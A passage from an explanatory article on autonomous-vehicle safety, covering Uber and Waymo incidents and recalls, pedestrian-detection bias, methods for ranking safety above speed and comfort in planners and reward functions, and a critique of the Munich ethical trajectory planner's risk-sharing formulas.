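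Uber afterwards changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal, and it removed the one-second delay. In the company's simulation, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45. A slower car has more time to check a doubtful object before it has to brake, so lower speed reduces both misses and needless stops.

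### When the warning is a school bus

A driver who meets a stopped school bus with flashing red lights has to stop even if no child is in view, because one may be about to cross. An autonomous car likewise has to treat the bus as evidence of people it cannot yet detect. To do this, it has to recognise the state of an object as well as its type, and stay stopped even when the road looks clear.

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after one in Atlanta drove round a stopped bus, close to students who were getting off. The agency thought earlier incidents were very likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

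Waymo described the cause of one group of failures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school and public buses. In August 2025, the company changed how its software predicted the behaviour of others on the road. After that, when a car had recognised a school bus and begun to yield, the software sometimes classified the car as an obstruction, and the car drove past the bus to clear the path. The change to prediction had let the feature override the rule for yielding to school buses.

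The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had new software by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. It argued that the car could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That is true but incomplete, because the law requires drivers to stop for the very reason that a child can come out from in front of a bus too close for anyone to brake in time.

By 1 December, the Austin school district had counted 20 violations since the start of the school year, the latest after the update, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were getting on and off buses, and said the company refused. Waymo pointed to its overall record, saying its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than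 human drivers do. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't address the district's complaint about a particular and predictable danger to children.

A human helped cause one of the later incidents. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus picking up students on the opposite side of the road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo car, and nobody was hurt.

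This was a different fault from the one in the recall. The car was uncertain, stopped and asked for help, as a cautious design should, but it then accepted a wrong answer. A remote agent's reply is better treated as one more uncertain reading. Suppose the car estimates a 50% chance that the bus's signals are on, and agents answer wrongly once in 100 times. After a "No", there is still a 1% chance that the signals are on. The chance that a child is about to step out is lower still, but waiting for the bus to leave also has far smaller drawbacks than a hard stop, so the case for staying put would remain strong. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and the agent's reasons for answering "No" are not public.

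On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents in its first investigation had happened after Waymo finished updating its cars. Correcting one fault had therefore not made the cars reliable around school buses. This doesn't prove that the update failed to correct the original fault, since the later incidents may have had other causes, as the one in January did, and school districts were by then watching for them. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation.

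### Which people detectors miss

The threshold formula treats everyone alike, but detection software doesn't find everyone equally well. The largest recent measurements come from Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*. They ran eight research detectors on photographs from 31 European cities, which contained 194,909 labelled pedestrians, and counted how many each detector missed. The results depend on the lowest confidence score, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the user chooses to accept. Three of the eight detectors show how much that choice matters:

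| Detector | Missed, accepting any score | Missed, 0.25 or above | Missed, 0.5 or above | Missed, 0.75 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| YOLOv12-S, without pedestrian training | 5.9% | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% |

A score of 0.25 doesn't necessarily mean a 25% chance that the object is a person. Designers have to check how often objects with each score turn out to be people before applying the braking formula.

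Posture and hidden body parts affected how often the detectors missed pedestrians. At a minimum score of 0.25, the eight detectors missed an average of 22% of pedestrians. When something hid a hip, knee or ankle, the miss rate rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 12 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 5 for a part of the head. Parked cars hide the lower body, and they hide more of a child than of an adult. People standing with their legs together, as they often do when waiting to cross, had a miss rate about 7 points higher than people whose legs were bent or apart. Detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than people facing the camera or turned away from it, and someone crossing in front of a car is usually side-on. These gaps persisted when the researchers looked only at people who appeared larger in the photographs.

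For age, skin tone and lighting, the figures are older or come from smaller samples. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite Brandao (2019), who found that detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. They also cite Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), who measured 2.8% lower precision for people with darker skin in low light. Li and colleagues (2025) found a miss rate 1.19% higher for women than for men, and stronger biases at night, but they labelled fewer than 5,000 pedestrians per dataset by hand. The gap for children is the most worrying, because children's behaviour is also harder to predict.

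None of these figures describes a robotaxi in service. The main study tested detectors on single photographs, while a Waymo car combines cameras, radar and laser scanners and takes many readings a second. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so darkness should affect it much less than a camera. Repeated readings also help. If each one independently missed 20% of people, only about 3 people in 10,000 would be missed five times in a row. But a child whose legs are behind a parked car is likely to stay half hidden for all five readings, so the misses are not independent. Outsiders can't tell how much the additional sensors narrow the gaps, because robotaxi companies do not appear to publish miss rates by age, skin tone or posture.

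Bias can also affect whether a vehicle yields to a pedestrian it has detected. Human drivers show racial and gender bias in yielding, and *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) reports that language models can reproduce this bias. Its benchmark tests general-purpose models, including some that process images, rather than the software of any car now carrying passengers. A company that used such a model to drive would need to check which pedestrians its cars yield to, as well as which ones they detect.

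## Three ways to rank safety above speed and comfort

Once a car detects a person ahead, its planner still has to compare that person's safety with the passengers' time and comfort. Designers can give safety priority through a weighted sum, a hard constraint or a lexicographic order. Given the same information, a car can act differently depending on which method it uses.

Suppose an automated car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. It can pass close, pass wide by crossing the centre line, or wait until the road ahead is clear. The figures below are invented, and one unit of harm equals one broken wrist.

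| Action | Risk | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 0.00002 | 0 s |
| Pass wide | 0.000004 | 2 s |
| Wait | 0.000001 | 20 s |

On average, the close pass causes one broken wrist in 50,000 attempts, the wide pass one in 250,000 and waiting one in a million. Waiting carries some risk because a driver behind might hit the car and push it into the cyclist.

### Weighted sums

A cost function gives each trajectory a number, and the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest. In a weighted sum, the designer multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. For the cyclist:

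cost = delay + w × risk

The weight w is the number of seconds of delay that the designer will accept to avoid one unit of risk. Three values of w produce three different decisions:

| Weight w | Cost of passing close | Cost of passing wide | Cost of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 | 2.4 | 20.1 | Pass close |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 6 | 21 | Pass wide |
| 10,000,000 | 200 | 42 | 30 | Wait |

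The car passes close at weights below 125,000 and waits at weights above 6 million. A weight of one million makes a broken wrist count as much as about 12 days of delay. Even the highest weight in the table gives the cyclist only limited priority, because the car would pass wide if waiting took more than 32 seconds.

In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) compared cost functions to consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Their simplest cost function adds a car's squared distance from its intended path to the size of its steering changes, with a separate weight on each. More weight on steering changes makes the car turn more gently but drift further from the path. Designers can also adjust weights to suit a vehicle's job, such as by putting more weight on comfort in a taxi or making an ambulance leave more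 room around pedestrians.

Engineers can put safety first by giving it a very large weight, but Gerdes and Thornton warned that this works only up to a point. When one weight is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, the calculation can become unstable, and the car may steer or brake abruptly. They also thought that a trade-off obscures the real priority, because nobody wants to calculate how much smooth steering is worth a pedestrian's life. They preferred to tell the car to avoid the collision however sharply it has to steer.

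Researchers still use weighted sums, partly because these sums handle uncertainty well. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) describes speed controllers that set a car's acceleration according to how likely a pedestrian is to cross. Thornton tested them in real time in an experimental vehicle on a closed course.

Before choosing a weight for risk, the designer also has to decide whose risk to include. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 traffic scenarios with a planner that combined risk and travel efficiency in one cost function. At a T-junction, the planner turned left ahead of another vehicle when it counted only the risk to its own car. When it averaged in the risk to other road users, it stopped and let the vehicle pass. Across the scenarios, averaging lowered the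 risk cost for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The other vehicles did not react to the car, so real traffic might produce different figures.

### The crash rates that published weights allow

A set of weights implies a crash rate that the designer is willing to accept, even if nobody has calculated it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to calculate it for reinforcement learning, in which software learns to drive by trial and error from a score. The formula for the score, called a reward function, is a cost function with its sign reversed. The paper reviews 19 publications and examines ten of them closely. The calculation was possible for nine of those ten.

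For each of the nine, they estimated the total reward for staying parked, for completing a trip and for crashing halfway. Seven gave the crash a higher score than staying parked. One of these, from the paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA, awarded 1 point for each metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage. A car that drove 500 metres and then crashed would earn about 501 points, while a parked car would earn none.

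For the other two, Knox and colleagues worked out how often the car could crash before parking became the better choice. They looked for the probability of success, p, that would give driving and parking the same expected reward, G:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One of the two reward functions was for crossing an intersection. It awarded 1 point for getting across and deducted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A successful four-second crossing therefore scored 0.8, a crash halfway scored −10.1, and staying still until the 20-second limit scored −1. This gives:

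p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

At that probability, the car completes about five crossings for every crash. Each crossing is roughly 20 metres long, so the software would score better by driving than by parking even if it crashed once every 0.11 km.

The strictest of the nine reward functions would allow a crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimated that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. To limit the intersection software to that driver's rate, roughly one crash every 2,000 km, its designers would have had to raise the collision penalty from 10 points to about 180,000.

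All nine reward functions came from research papers, and one was for a racing game. The calculations also assume speeds and trip lengths, but the gaps are so large that better assumptions probably wouldn't close them.

A practical argument for low penalties is that software crashes often when it starts learning, and a heavy penalty can teach it not to move. Knox and colleagues replied that researchers could start with software that already drives fairly well, or gradually raise the penalty to its proper value during training. But all eight teams that described their methods had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the software drove satisfactorily. The resulting weights reflect what made training work, which may have little to do with how much risk people find acceptable.

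Thirteen of the 19 publications used reward functions that rewarded or penalised driving habits as well as results. One deducted points for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. In the cyclist example, a similar penalty for crossing the centre line would favour the close pass.

Knox and colleagues suggested expressing every outcome in money, as the US Department of Transportation already does when it puts a dollar value on preventing a death. A manufacturer that used such a figure would at least have to defend a number that outsiders could recognise.

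### Hard constraints

A hard constraint excludes unacceptable trajectories before the planner compares the rest. With a risk limit of 0.000005, the car cannot pass the cyclist closely, however much time that would save. Of the two remaining actions, passing wide is faster, so the planner chooses it. The Munich planner in the next section also sets a maximum acceptable risk. Other designs enforce limits outside the planner, with safety filters such as control barrier functions.

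Gerdes and Thornton compared constraints with deontological ethics, which holds that some duties apply whatever the consequences. They wrote that a car constrained to collision-free paths would avoid any preventable crash, because comfort could never override the constraint. In practice, this guarantee also requires the car to detect other road users and predict their movements correctly. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein also represent ethical considerations as constraints on planning in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*.

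A planner with hard constraints needs a way to choose when every available action breaks one. If the risk limit in the cyclist example were 0.0000005, even waiting would exceed it. A car might also have to cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash, even though another constraint forbids crossing it. Each additional constraint makes such conflicts more likely.

Gerdes and Thornton's solution was a slack variable, which measures how far a trajectory exceeds a limit. The constraint holds as long as some trajectory satisfies it. If none does, the planner gives each violation a very large penalty and looks for the lowest total. Designers can rank the constraints by penalizing some violations more heavily than others. The planner therefore goes back to a weighted sum in an emergency, so designers who use hard constraints still have to choose weights for the situations where people are in most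 danger.

Limiting the risk of each manoeuvre doesn't limit the total. A car that passed 200,000 cyclists at a risk of 0.000005 each would, on average, cause one broken wrist. A constrained decision process deals with this by limiting the expected risk over a whole trip. It looks for the policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected reward J while keeping the expected total risk D within a limit η:

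maximise J(π), subject to D(π) ≤ η

Software usually solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on risk:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(D(π) − η)

During training, λ rises while the risk is above the limit and falls while it is below. It works like the weight w, except that training finds its value from the limit the designer chooses.

Because the limit applies to an average, it can allow some very risky actions. Suppose the limit is 0.000005 and each trip involves one cyclist. Always passing wide has a risk of 0.000004, which leaves some room. The policy with the least delay uses up that room by passing one cyclist in 16 closely:

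(1 × 0.00002 + 15 × 0.000004) / 16 = 0.000005

The average risk equals the limit, but one cyclist in 16 faces four times that risk. A designer who wants to protect every cyclist has to apply the limit to every pass.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used a constrained decision process to train a simulated car on 1,300 real traffic scenes, then tested it on 75 others. Under the strictest of three limits, the average risk to other road users was 0.071 on the paper's scale. Similar software without a separate term for risk scored 0.398, and a version that subtracted risk from the reward scored 0.158. In one scene, the constrained car stayed behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic, while three other versions tried to overtake.

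The constraint alone did not produce this result. Dangerous moments are so rare in recorded traffic that the software learned little from them, and Li and Okhrin therefore made it revisit them more often during training. Without that change, the constrained software scored 0.165, slightly worse than the version with the penalty. Of the versions they compared in training under the loosest limit, only the full system stayed within it. Training may therefore fail to make software obey a "hard" constraint.

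The car also received accurate information about everyone nearby, which a real car would not have. The risk varied widely around the averages. The reward function gave pedestrians and cyclists some extra protection by deducting 15 points for hitting one of them and 10 for hitting another vehicle. The risk constraint treated all road users equally, though Li and Okhrin noted that designers could give vulnerable ones more weight there too.

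### Strict priority and the freezing robot problem

Under a lexicographic order, the planner compares the options' risks first and considers delay only if the risks are equal. In the cyclist example, it waits because waiting has the lowest risk, 0.000001, and it would still wait if that took 20 minutes.

This ranking best matches the demand that safety come before everything else, but it would make the car useless. When the road clears, passing the cyclist will probably still be slightly riskier than staying behind, so the car will keep waiting. It would not even have started the trip, because almost any journey is riskier than staying parked.

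Knox and colleagues' test shows why this happens. It relies on the continuity axiom of utility theory. Under this axiom, if driving successfully is better than parking and crashing is worse, there must be some crash probability at which driving is exactly as good as parking. A strict order breaks the axiom because, if parking has no crash risk, any crash probability above zero makes driving the worse choice.

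Roboticists call a related failure the freezing robot problem. A robot crossing a crowded hall predicts where each person might be over the next few seconds. The further ahead it predicts, the less certain it becomes, until people's possible positions fill the space in front of it. Every path then appears to risk a collision, so the robot stops, even though people would have stepped aside. Better predictions of how people make room can help, but they can't keep a planner with a strict order of priorities from freezing, because its estimate of the risk will almost never reach exactly zero.

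A hard constraint can also freeze a robot if the limit is too low. A planner that leaves out the danger of stopping on a fast road will overestimate how safe stopping is.

Strict priority causes another problem when designers apply it to people. Li and Okhrin describe an earlier controller that ranks road users by priority and reduces the risk to each in turn. If the ranking is strict, a tiny reduction in risk for the person at the top can justify a large increase for the next person down.

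### Why thresholds bring back a judgement about risk

Designers can keep the order and still let the robot move by treating any risk below a threshold as zero. The planner then compares only the excess:

excess risk = max(0, risk − threshold)

With a threshold of 0.000005, passing wide and waiting both have an excess of zero. The planner breaks the tie by choosing the option with less delay, so the car passes wide, as it did under the hard constraint. Unlike the hard constraint, this method also ranks the options when all of them are above the threshold, so the planner can always choose one.

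The threshold, however, is a judgement about how much risk to accept. With a threshold of 0.000002 the car waits, at 0.000005 it passes wide, and at 0.00002 it passes close, the same three decisions that the three weights produced. A designer who puts safety strictly first therefore still has to decide how much danger to a cyclist is worth 18 seconds of a passenger's time. A threshold is easier to state in public, though, because "no more than one injury in 200,000 passes" means more to most people than a weight of one million seconds.

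The ranking can become circular if designers try to avoid a fixed threshold by treating two risks as equal whenever they are close together. Suppose the planner ignores any difference smaller than 0.000017. Passing close beats passing wide because their risks count as equal and passing close is faster. Passing wide beats waiting for the same reason. But waiting beats passing close, because waiting is safer by 0.000019, which is too much to ignore. Each action loses to one of the others, so the planner's choice depends on the order in which it compares them.

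### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible ranking that the self-driving company nuTonomy used in its cars. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook arranges the rules by priority but can leave some unranked relative to each other. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked rule. When designers rank every rule in a single line, the rulebook becomes a lexicographic order.

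Censi and colleagues wanted a car to behave as well as possible even when it has to break a rule. Their example rule against harm measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone will still slow down as much as it can. Uber's software in Tempe, by contrast, was not designed to brake hard once it could no longer prevent the crash.

Thresholds within the rules help to keep the car moving. In a test with a stationary vehicle in the lane, the rule for clearance was:

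violation = max(0, C₀ − gap)

C₀ is the clearance the designers want, and any larger gap counts as full compliance. When clearance ranked above staying in lane, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. When the two rules were reversed, the car stayed in its lane and passed too close. Both rulebooks ranked getting past the obstacle above clearance, so the car could not have waited under either one. That order may be right when the obstacle is a parked car, but it would be a poor one when the obstacle is a cyclist.

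Designers can also combine rules of equal rank in a weighted sum. For a lane change near an intersection, Censi and colleagues summed a penalty for late lane changes and a penalty for sharp turns, and the path depended on the weight given to sharp turns. A single rulebook can contain a strict order, thresholds and weights, so designers can balance comfort against convenience while keeping safety above both.

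Another of their tests shows that a strict order can lead to a faster crash. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when its planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead and were moving slowly towards it, one in each lane. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², it could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and accepted a faster impact with the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. Under that order, it would have stayed in its lane however much slower the crash in the opposite lane would have been.

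### Who should set the ranking

NuTonomy's working rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They considered it settled that human safety comes first, but every other priority open to debate. They also argued that the rules and priorities for safety and liability should be set in regulations after an informed public discussion, not chosen by engineers.

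They were more willing to let software learn details such as C₀, which a car could learn from how local people drive. They claimed that this could never compromise safety, even with malicious data, because the safety rules would stay at the top of the ranking. But those rules protect people only from the dangers they cover. If local drivers habitually pass cyclists with very little room, the car will learn a small C₀, and a rule against collisions will not prevent near misses.

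More generally, Knox and colleagues noted that nobody can fully check a learned reward function without already knowing the correct one. Their test offers a partial check that needs only the scores the function gives to a successful trip, a crash and a parked car, so a regulator could apply it without following how the software learned them. A manufacturer that publicly rejected a rate of one crash per kilometre would then find it hard to defend a scoring formula that allows that rate.

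## Planners that share out risk among road users

When a car between a lorry and a cyclist moves away from the lorry, its passengers are safer but the cyclist is in more danger. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner from the Technical University of Munich that is designed to divide such risk fairly. The planner generates candidate trajectories and estimates each road user's risk on each one. It then sorts the trajectories by validity, scores those in the best available group, and carries out the one with the best score.

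### Candidate trajectories and collision probabilities

The planner describes the car's position by its distance along a reference path and its sideways offset from that path. It varies the car's final offset and speed, then connects the car's present state to each combination with a smooth curve. For example, five offsets and ten speeds would give 50 trajectories.

Each plan covers two seconds. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) explains that longer plans took more computing time and brought no significant improvement in preliminary experiments. But two seconds is short for some decisions. Braking at 7 m/s², a car can stop in that time only from about 14 m/s (31 mph) or less. If a car pulls out to overtake at 20 m/s and another is approaching at the same speed from more than 80 metres away, they cannot meet within two seconds,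 so the planner finds no risk of collision between them.

A neural network predicts where the other road users will be at intervals of 0.1 seconds, using up to two seconds of their past positions and an image of the road layout. For each moment, it produces a bell-shaped distribution around the most likely position. The distribution is wider when the prediction is less certain. The planner calculates the collision probability by adding up the part of this distribution that the car's body would cover.

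This probability reflects only uncertainty about where people will go, not errors in detecting them. Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same network in their own planner and found that it often made overconfident, physically impossible predictions, particularly for the first moments, which matter most in an emergency. Whenever a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit, they replaced it with a simpler one that assumed a constant speed and rate of turn.

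### The harm formula

To turn a probability into a risk, the planner needs an estimate of harm. It first calculates how abruptly the collision would change each party's speed. For road users A and B, with masses m and speeds v, whose directions of travel differ by an angle α, the change for A is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

The lighter party's speed changes more. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the formula gives a change of 9.5 m/s for the pedestrian and 0.5 m/s for the car.

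A second formula converts the change in speed into harm, H, on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

H is the probability of a serious injury, meaning level 3 or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to NHTSA's sample of US crash reports, separately for people inside and outside vehicles. The coefficient c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. In the raw data, impacts on the driver's side looked worse than impacts on the other side because the driver's seat is always occupied, so the team made the values symmetrical.

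Li and Okhrin use the same formula and list values of 4.457 for c₀ and 0.177 for c₁, with c_area at 0.244 for a side impact and −0.431 for a rear impact. With these values, a speed change of 50 km/h gives a harm of 0.15 for a side impact and 0.08 for a rear impact. If c_area is zero for a frontal impact, the harm is 0.12. They list no separate values for pedestrians and cyclists.

The formula is least accurate when Δv is close to zero. With the same coefficients, it gives a harm of 0.011 even for a frontal collision with no change in speed. Geisslinger expected this not to matter, since two stationary objects don't collide. But a car that hits a pedestrian hardly changes speed. In the example above, the formula gives the car's occupants a 1.2% chance of serious injury, which seems far too high. A planner that weighs their risk against the pedestrian's would therefore give the occupants somewhat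 too much protection.

Geisslinger and colleagues left property damage out of the harm model, along with age, gender and every other personal characteristic. They also declined to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, and instead used the probability of a serious injury. But once a serious injury is almost certain, hitting someone faster hardly raises H, although it makes death more likely.

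The planner multiplies the collision probability by H to get the risk at each moment, then takes the highest value as the risk of the whole trajectory. It cannot simply add the values, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent. Taking the maximum means driving close beside a cyclist for two seconds counts the same as a brief pass with the same peak risk.

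### The maximum acceptable risk

The planner sorts trajectories into four validity levels. The lowest level contains trajectories that the car physically cannot follow. The second contains those that lead to a predicted collision, and the third contains those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, R_max. The remaining trajectories are valid and form the highest level. The planner always chooses from the highest level that contains any trajectories.

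The cost function depends on the level. Among valid trajectories, the planner adds up costs for risk, comfort and progress. If no valid trajectory exists, it considers only the risk:

cost = J_risk + J_comfort + J_mobility, if a valid trajectory exists

cost = J_risk, otherwise

This combines two of the ranking methods from the previous section. R_max is a hard constraint when the car can stay within it, and safety takes strict priority over speed and comfort when the car cannot. Below R_max, however, the planner can still accept slightly more danger in exchange for a shorter journey.

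In Geisslinger and colleagues' example, the car stays behind a cyclist because overtaking would exceed R_max. They did not give R_max a value. They suggested the safety of human drivers as an initial guide, but thought the public would demand a significantly higher standard from machines. The planner cannot determine which overtaking manoeuvres to reject until someone chooses a number.

### Total risk, equality and the worst-off

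J_risk is a weighted sum of several principles. The European Commission's expert group had recommended shared ethical principles for managing risk, and Geisslinger and colleagues argued that no single principle was enough. Three of the terms deal with how risk is spread across n road users:

- Total risk, which they call the Bayes principle: J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n
- Equality: J_E = the average difference in risk between two road users, over all pairs
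- Protection of the worst-off, or maximin: J_M = (the greatest H)^γ

The worst-off term does not include probability. Collision probabilities are usually low, so the greatest harm is normally much larger than any risk. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, reduces the harm value to a similar size.

Geisslinger gives a counterexample to each principle. In each one, the principle named in the last column leads to option A, while the other two lead to option B.

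| Option A | Option B | Chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other no risk | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 | Total risk |
| Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other no risk | Equality |
| They are certain to suffer harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 | Worst-off |

The equality example is the most damaging, since option A is worse for both people. The worst-off example is more debatable, because some people would accept a guaranteed moderate injury to avoid a 50% chance of the worst injury.

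The principles can also disagree over small differences. Suppose the car between the lorry and the cyclist has two trajectories to choose from. The following example leaves out the worst-off term and the lorry driver's risk, and gives total risk and equality equal weight:

| Trajectory | Risk to car | Risk to cyclist | J_B | J_E | J_B + J_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the cyclist | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
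| Closer to the lorry | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.002 | 0.023 |

A planner that minimises only total risk would drive closer to the cyclist. Adding equality reverses the choice, and would still do so with a much smaller weight, as long as that weight was more than one-eighteenth of the weight on total risk.

Equal weights can also favour a plan that adds risk and benefits nobody. Suppose the car could raise its own risk from 0.010 to 0.020 while the cyclist's stayed at 0.030. J_B + J_E would fall from 0.040 to 0.035, because the two risks would be closer together. The worst-off term may not prevent this, since it depends only on the greatest harm and not on how likely that harm is. Philosophers call this problem levelling down. Under these formulas, it can arise with any number of road users whenever equality has more than half the weight of total risk. A designer could avoid it by keeping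 the equality weight below one half. In the example above, any weight between one-eighteenth and one half would protect the cyclist without rewarding pointless danger to the car.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised how the Munich planner uses established principles. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary of the criticism, the planner takes some of the principles out of context, and they can directly oppose each other in certain situations. Geisslinger's counterexamples confirm that the principles conflict. A weighted sum settles each conflict, but the weights then determine whom the car protects. Geisslinger and colleagues left society to choose those weights, and Geisslinger later designed a survey to help find them.

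### Discounting the risk of people who break the rules

The fourth term gives less weight to a road user's risk the more responsible that person is for it. The responsibility of road user i, written rᵢ, ranges from 0 up to but not including 1. A value of 0.5 halves that person's contribution to the total-risk term.

Geisslinger and colleagues recognise three grounds for responsibility. The first is breaking a traffic rule, which the planner tests for by calculating the area each person could physically and legally reach. It treats a person as responsible for a potential collision outside that area. The second is the danger a vehicle's mass adds to traffic, so drivers always carry a small responsibility, however well they drive. The third is room for manoeuvre, which makes a driver who runs into the car ahead responsible for the crash. They leave the values of rᵢ to later research.

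The published formulas for this term need care. One version of the paper prints the total-risk term twice in its equation 7, with a plus sign and then with a minus sign where the responsibility term belongs:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_B

Taken literally, the two copies cancel out, and the planner ignores total risk. Geisslinger and colleagues' preprint of July 2022 has the responsibility term, J_R, in the right place and defines it as the sum of rᵢRᵢ. But the preprint divides total risk, but not J_R, by the number of road users. With two road users and a responsibility of 0.6, a rule-breaker's risk R would contribute R/2 − 0.6R, or −0.1R. A trajectory would score better if it put that person in more danger. With ten road users, any responsibility above 0.1 would have this effect.

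Geisslinger's thesis warns of this danger and divides J_R by the number of road users as well. Each person's contribution to the total-risk term then becomes:

(1 − rᵢ)Rᵢ / n

This is never negative, so the discount can't reward the car for endangering anyone. The equality term still causes the levelling-down problem.

Even with the correct formula, the discount can penalise people who are not to blame. A child chasing a ball or a woman fleeing an attacker may break the same rule as a careless adult. Suppose a child runs into the road. If the car brakes in its lane, the risks are 0.030 for the child and 0.005 for the car. If it also swerves, they are 0.020 and 0.012. Swerving has the lower total risk, 0.032 compared with 0.035. But setting the child's responsibility at 0.5 halves the weight of the child's risk, and the totals become 0.022 for swerving and 0.020 for staying in the lane. The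 car therefore stays in its lane, and the child's risk is 50% higher than if it had swerved.

The equality term limits the harm from the discount because it still counts the child's risk in full. In this example, an equality weight of 6% of the total-risk weight is enough to make the car swerve again. How much the discount harms a child therefore depends on these weights, which nobody has settled.

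Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's point that judging moral responsibility can be endlessly complicated. They accept that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for his life. They reply that a planner has only limited information and that perfect solutions will probably never exist, but that this should not stop engineers from putting ethical considerations into software. They also defend the discount as fair and say it encourages responsible behaviour, since pedestrians might otherwise step in front of automated cars, knowing that the cars will stop.

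The reply is a good reason to accept an imperfect planner, but not to include this discount. The planner works without it, and not knowing why someone is in the road is a reason not to blame them. The discount also can't deter a child who doesn't know it exists. The woman who died in Tempe was crossing away from any crosswalk, so a planner that treated such a crossing as illegal could have discounted her risk too. The case for discounting is stronger for drivers, who create most of the danger in traffic. A designer could keep the discount for drivers and set it to zero for pedestrians.

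### Results of the Munich simulations

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were written by hand to be dangerous. They compared this ethical planner, which gave all its principles equal weight, with a "selfish" one that minimised only the risk to its own car and a "standard" one that ignored risk.

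Since most risks were close to zero, the team compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner's own car faced a similar risk to the selfish planner's, but people outside the car faced much less. Vulnerable road users, who have no protective vehicle around them, such as pedestrians and cyclists, benefited most. The team concluded that vulnerable road users gained more than the car lost. They were still at higher risk than the others, because a collision harms them more.

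These figures are the planner's own estimates of risk, which it was built to reduce. Injuries in simulated crashes are a more independent test, and the ethical planner's advantage was less clear there. Total harm to vulnerable road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They still wrote that the crashes "essentially confirm" the results on risk, which seems too strong a claim for vulnerable road users, the group the planner was most meant to protect.

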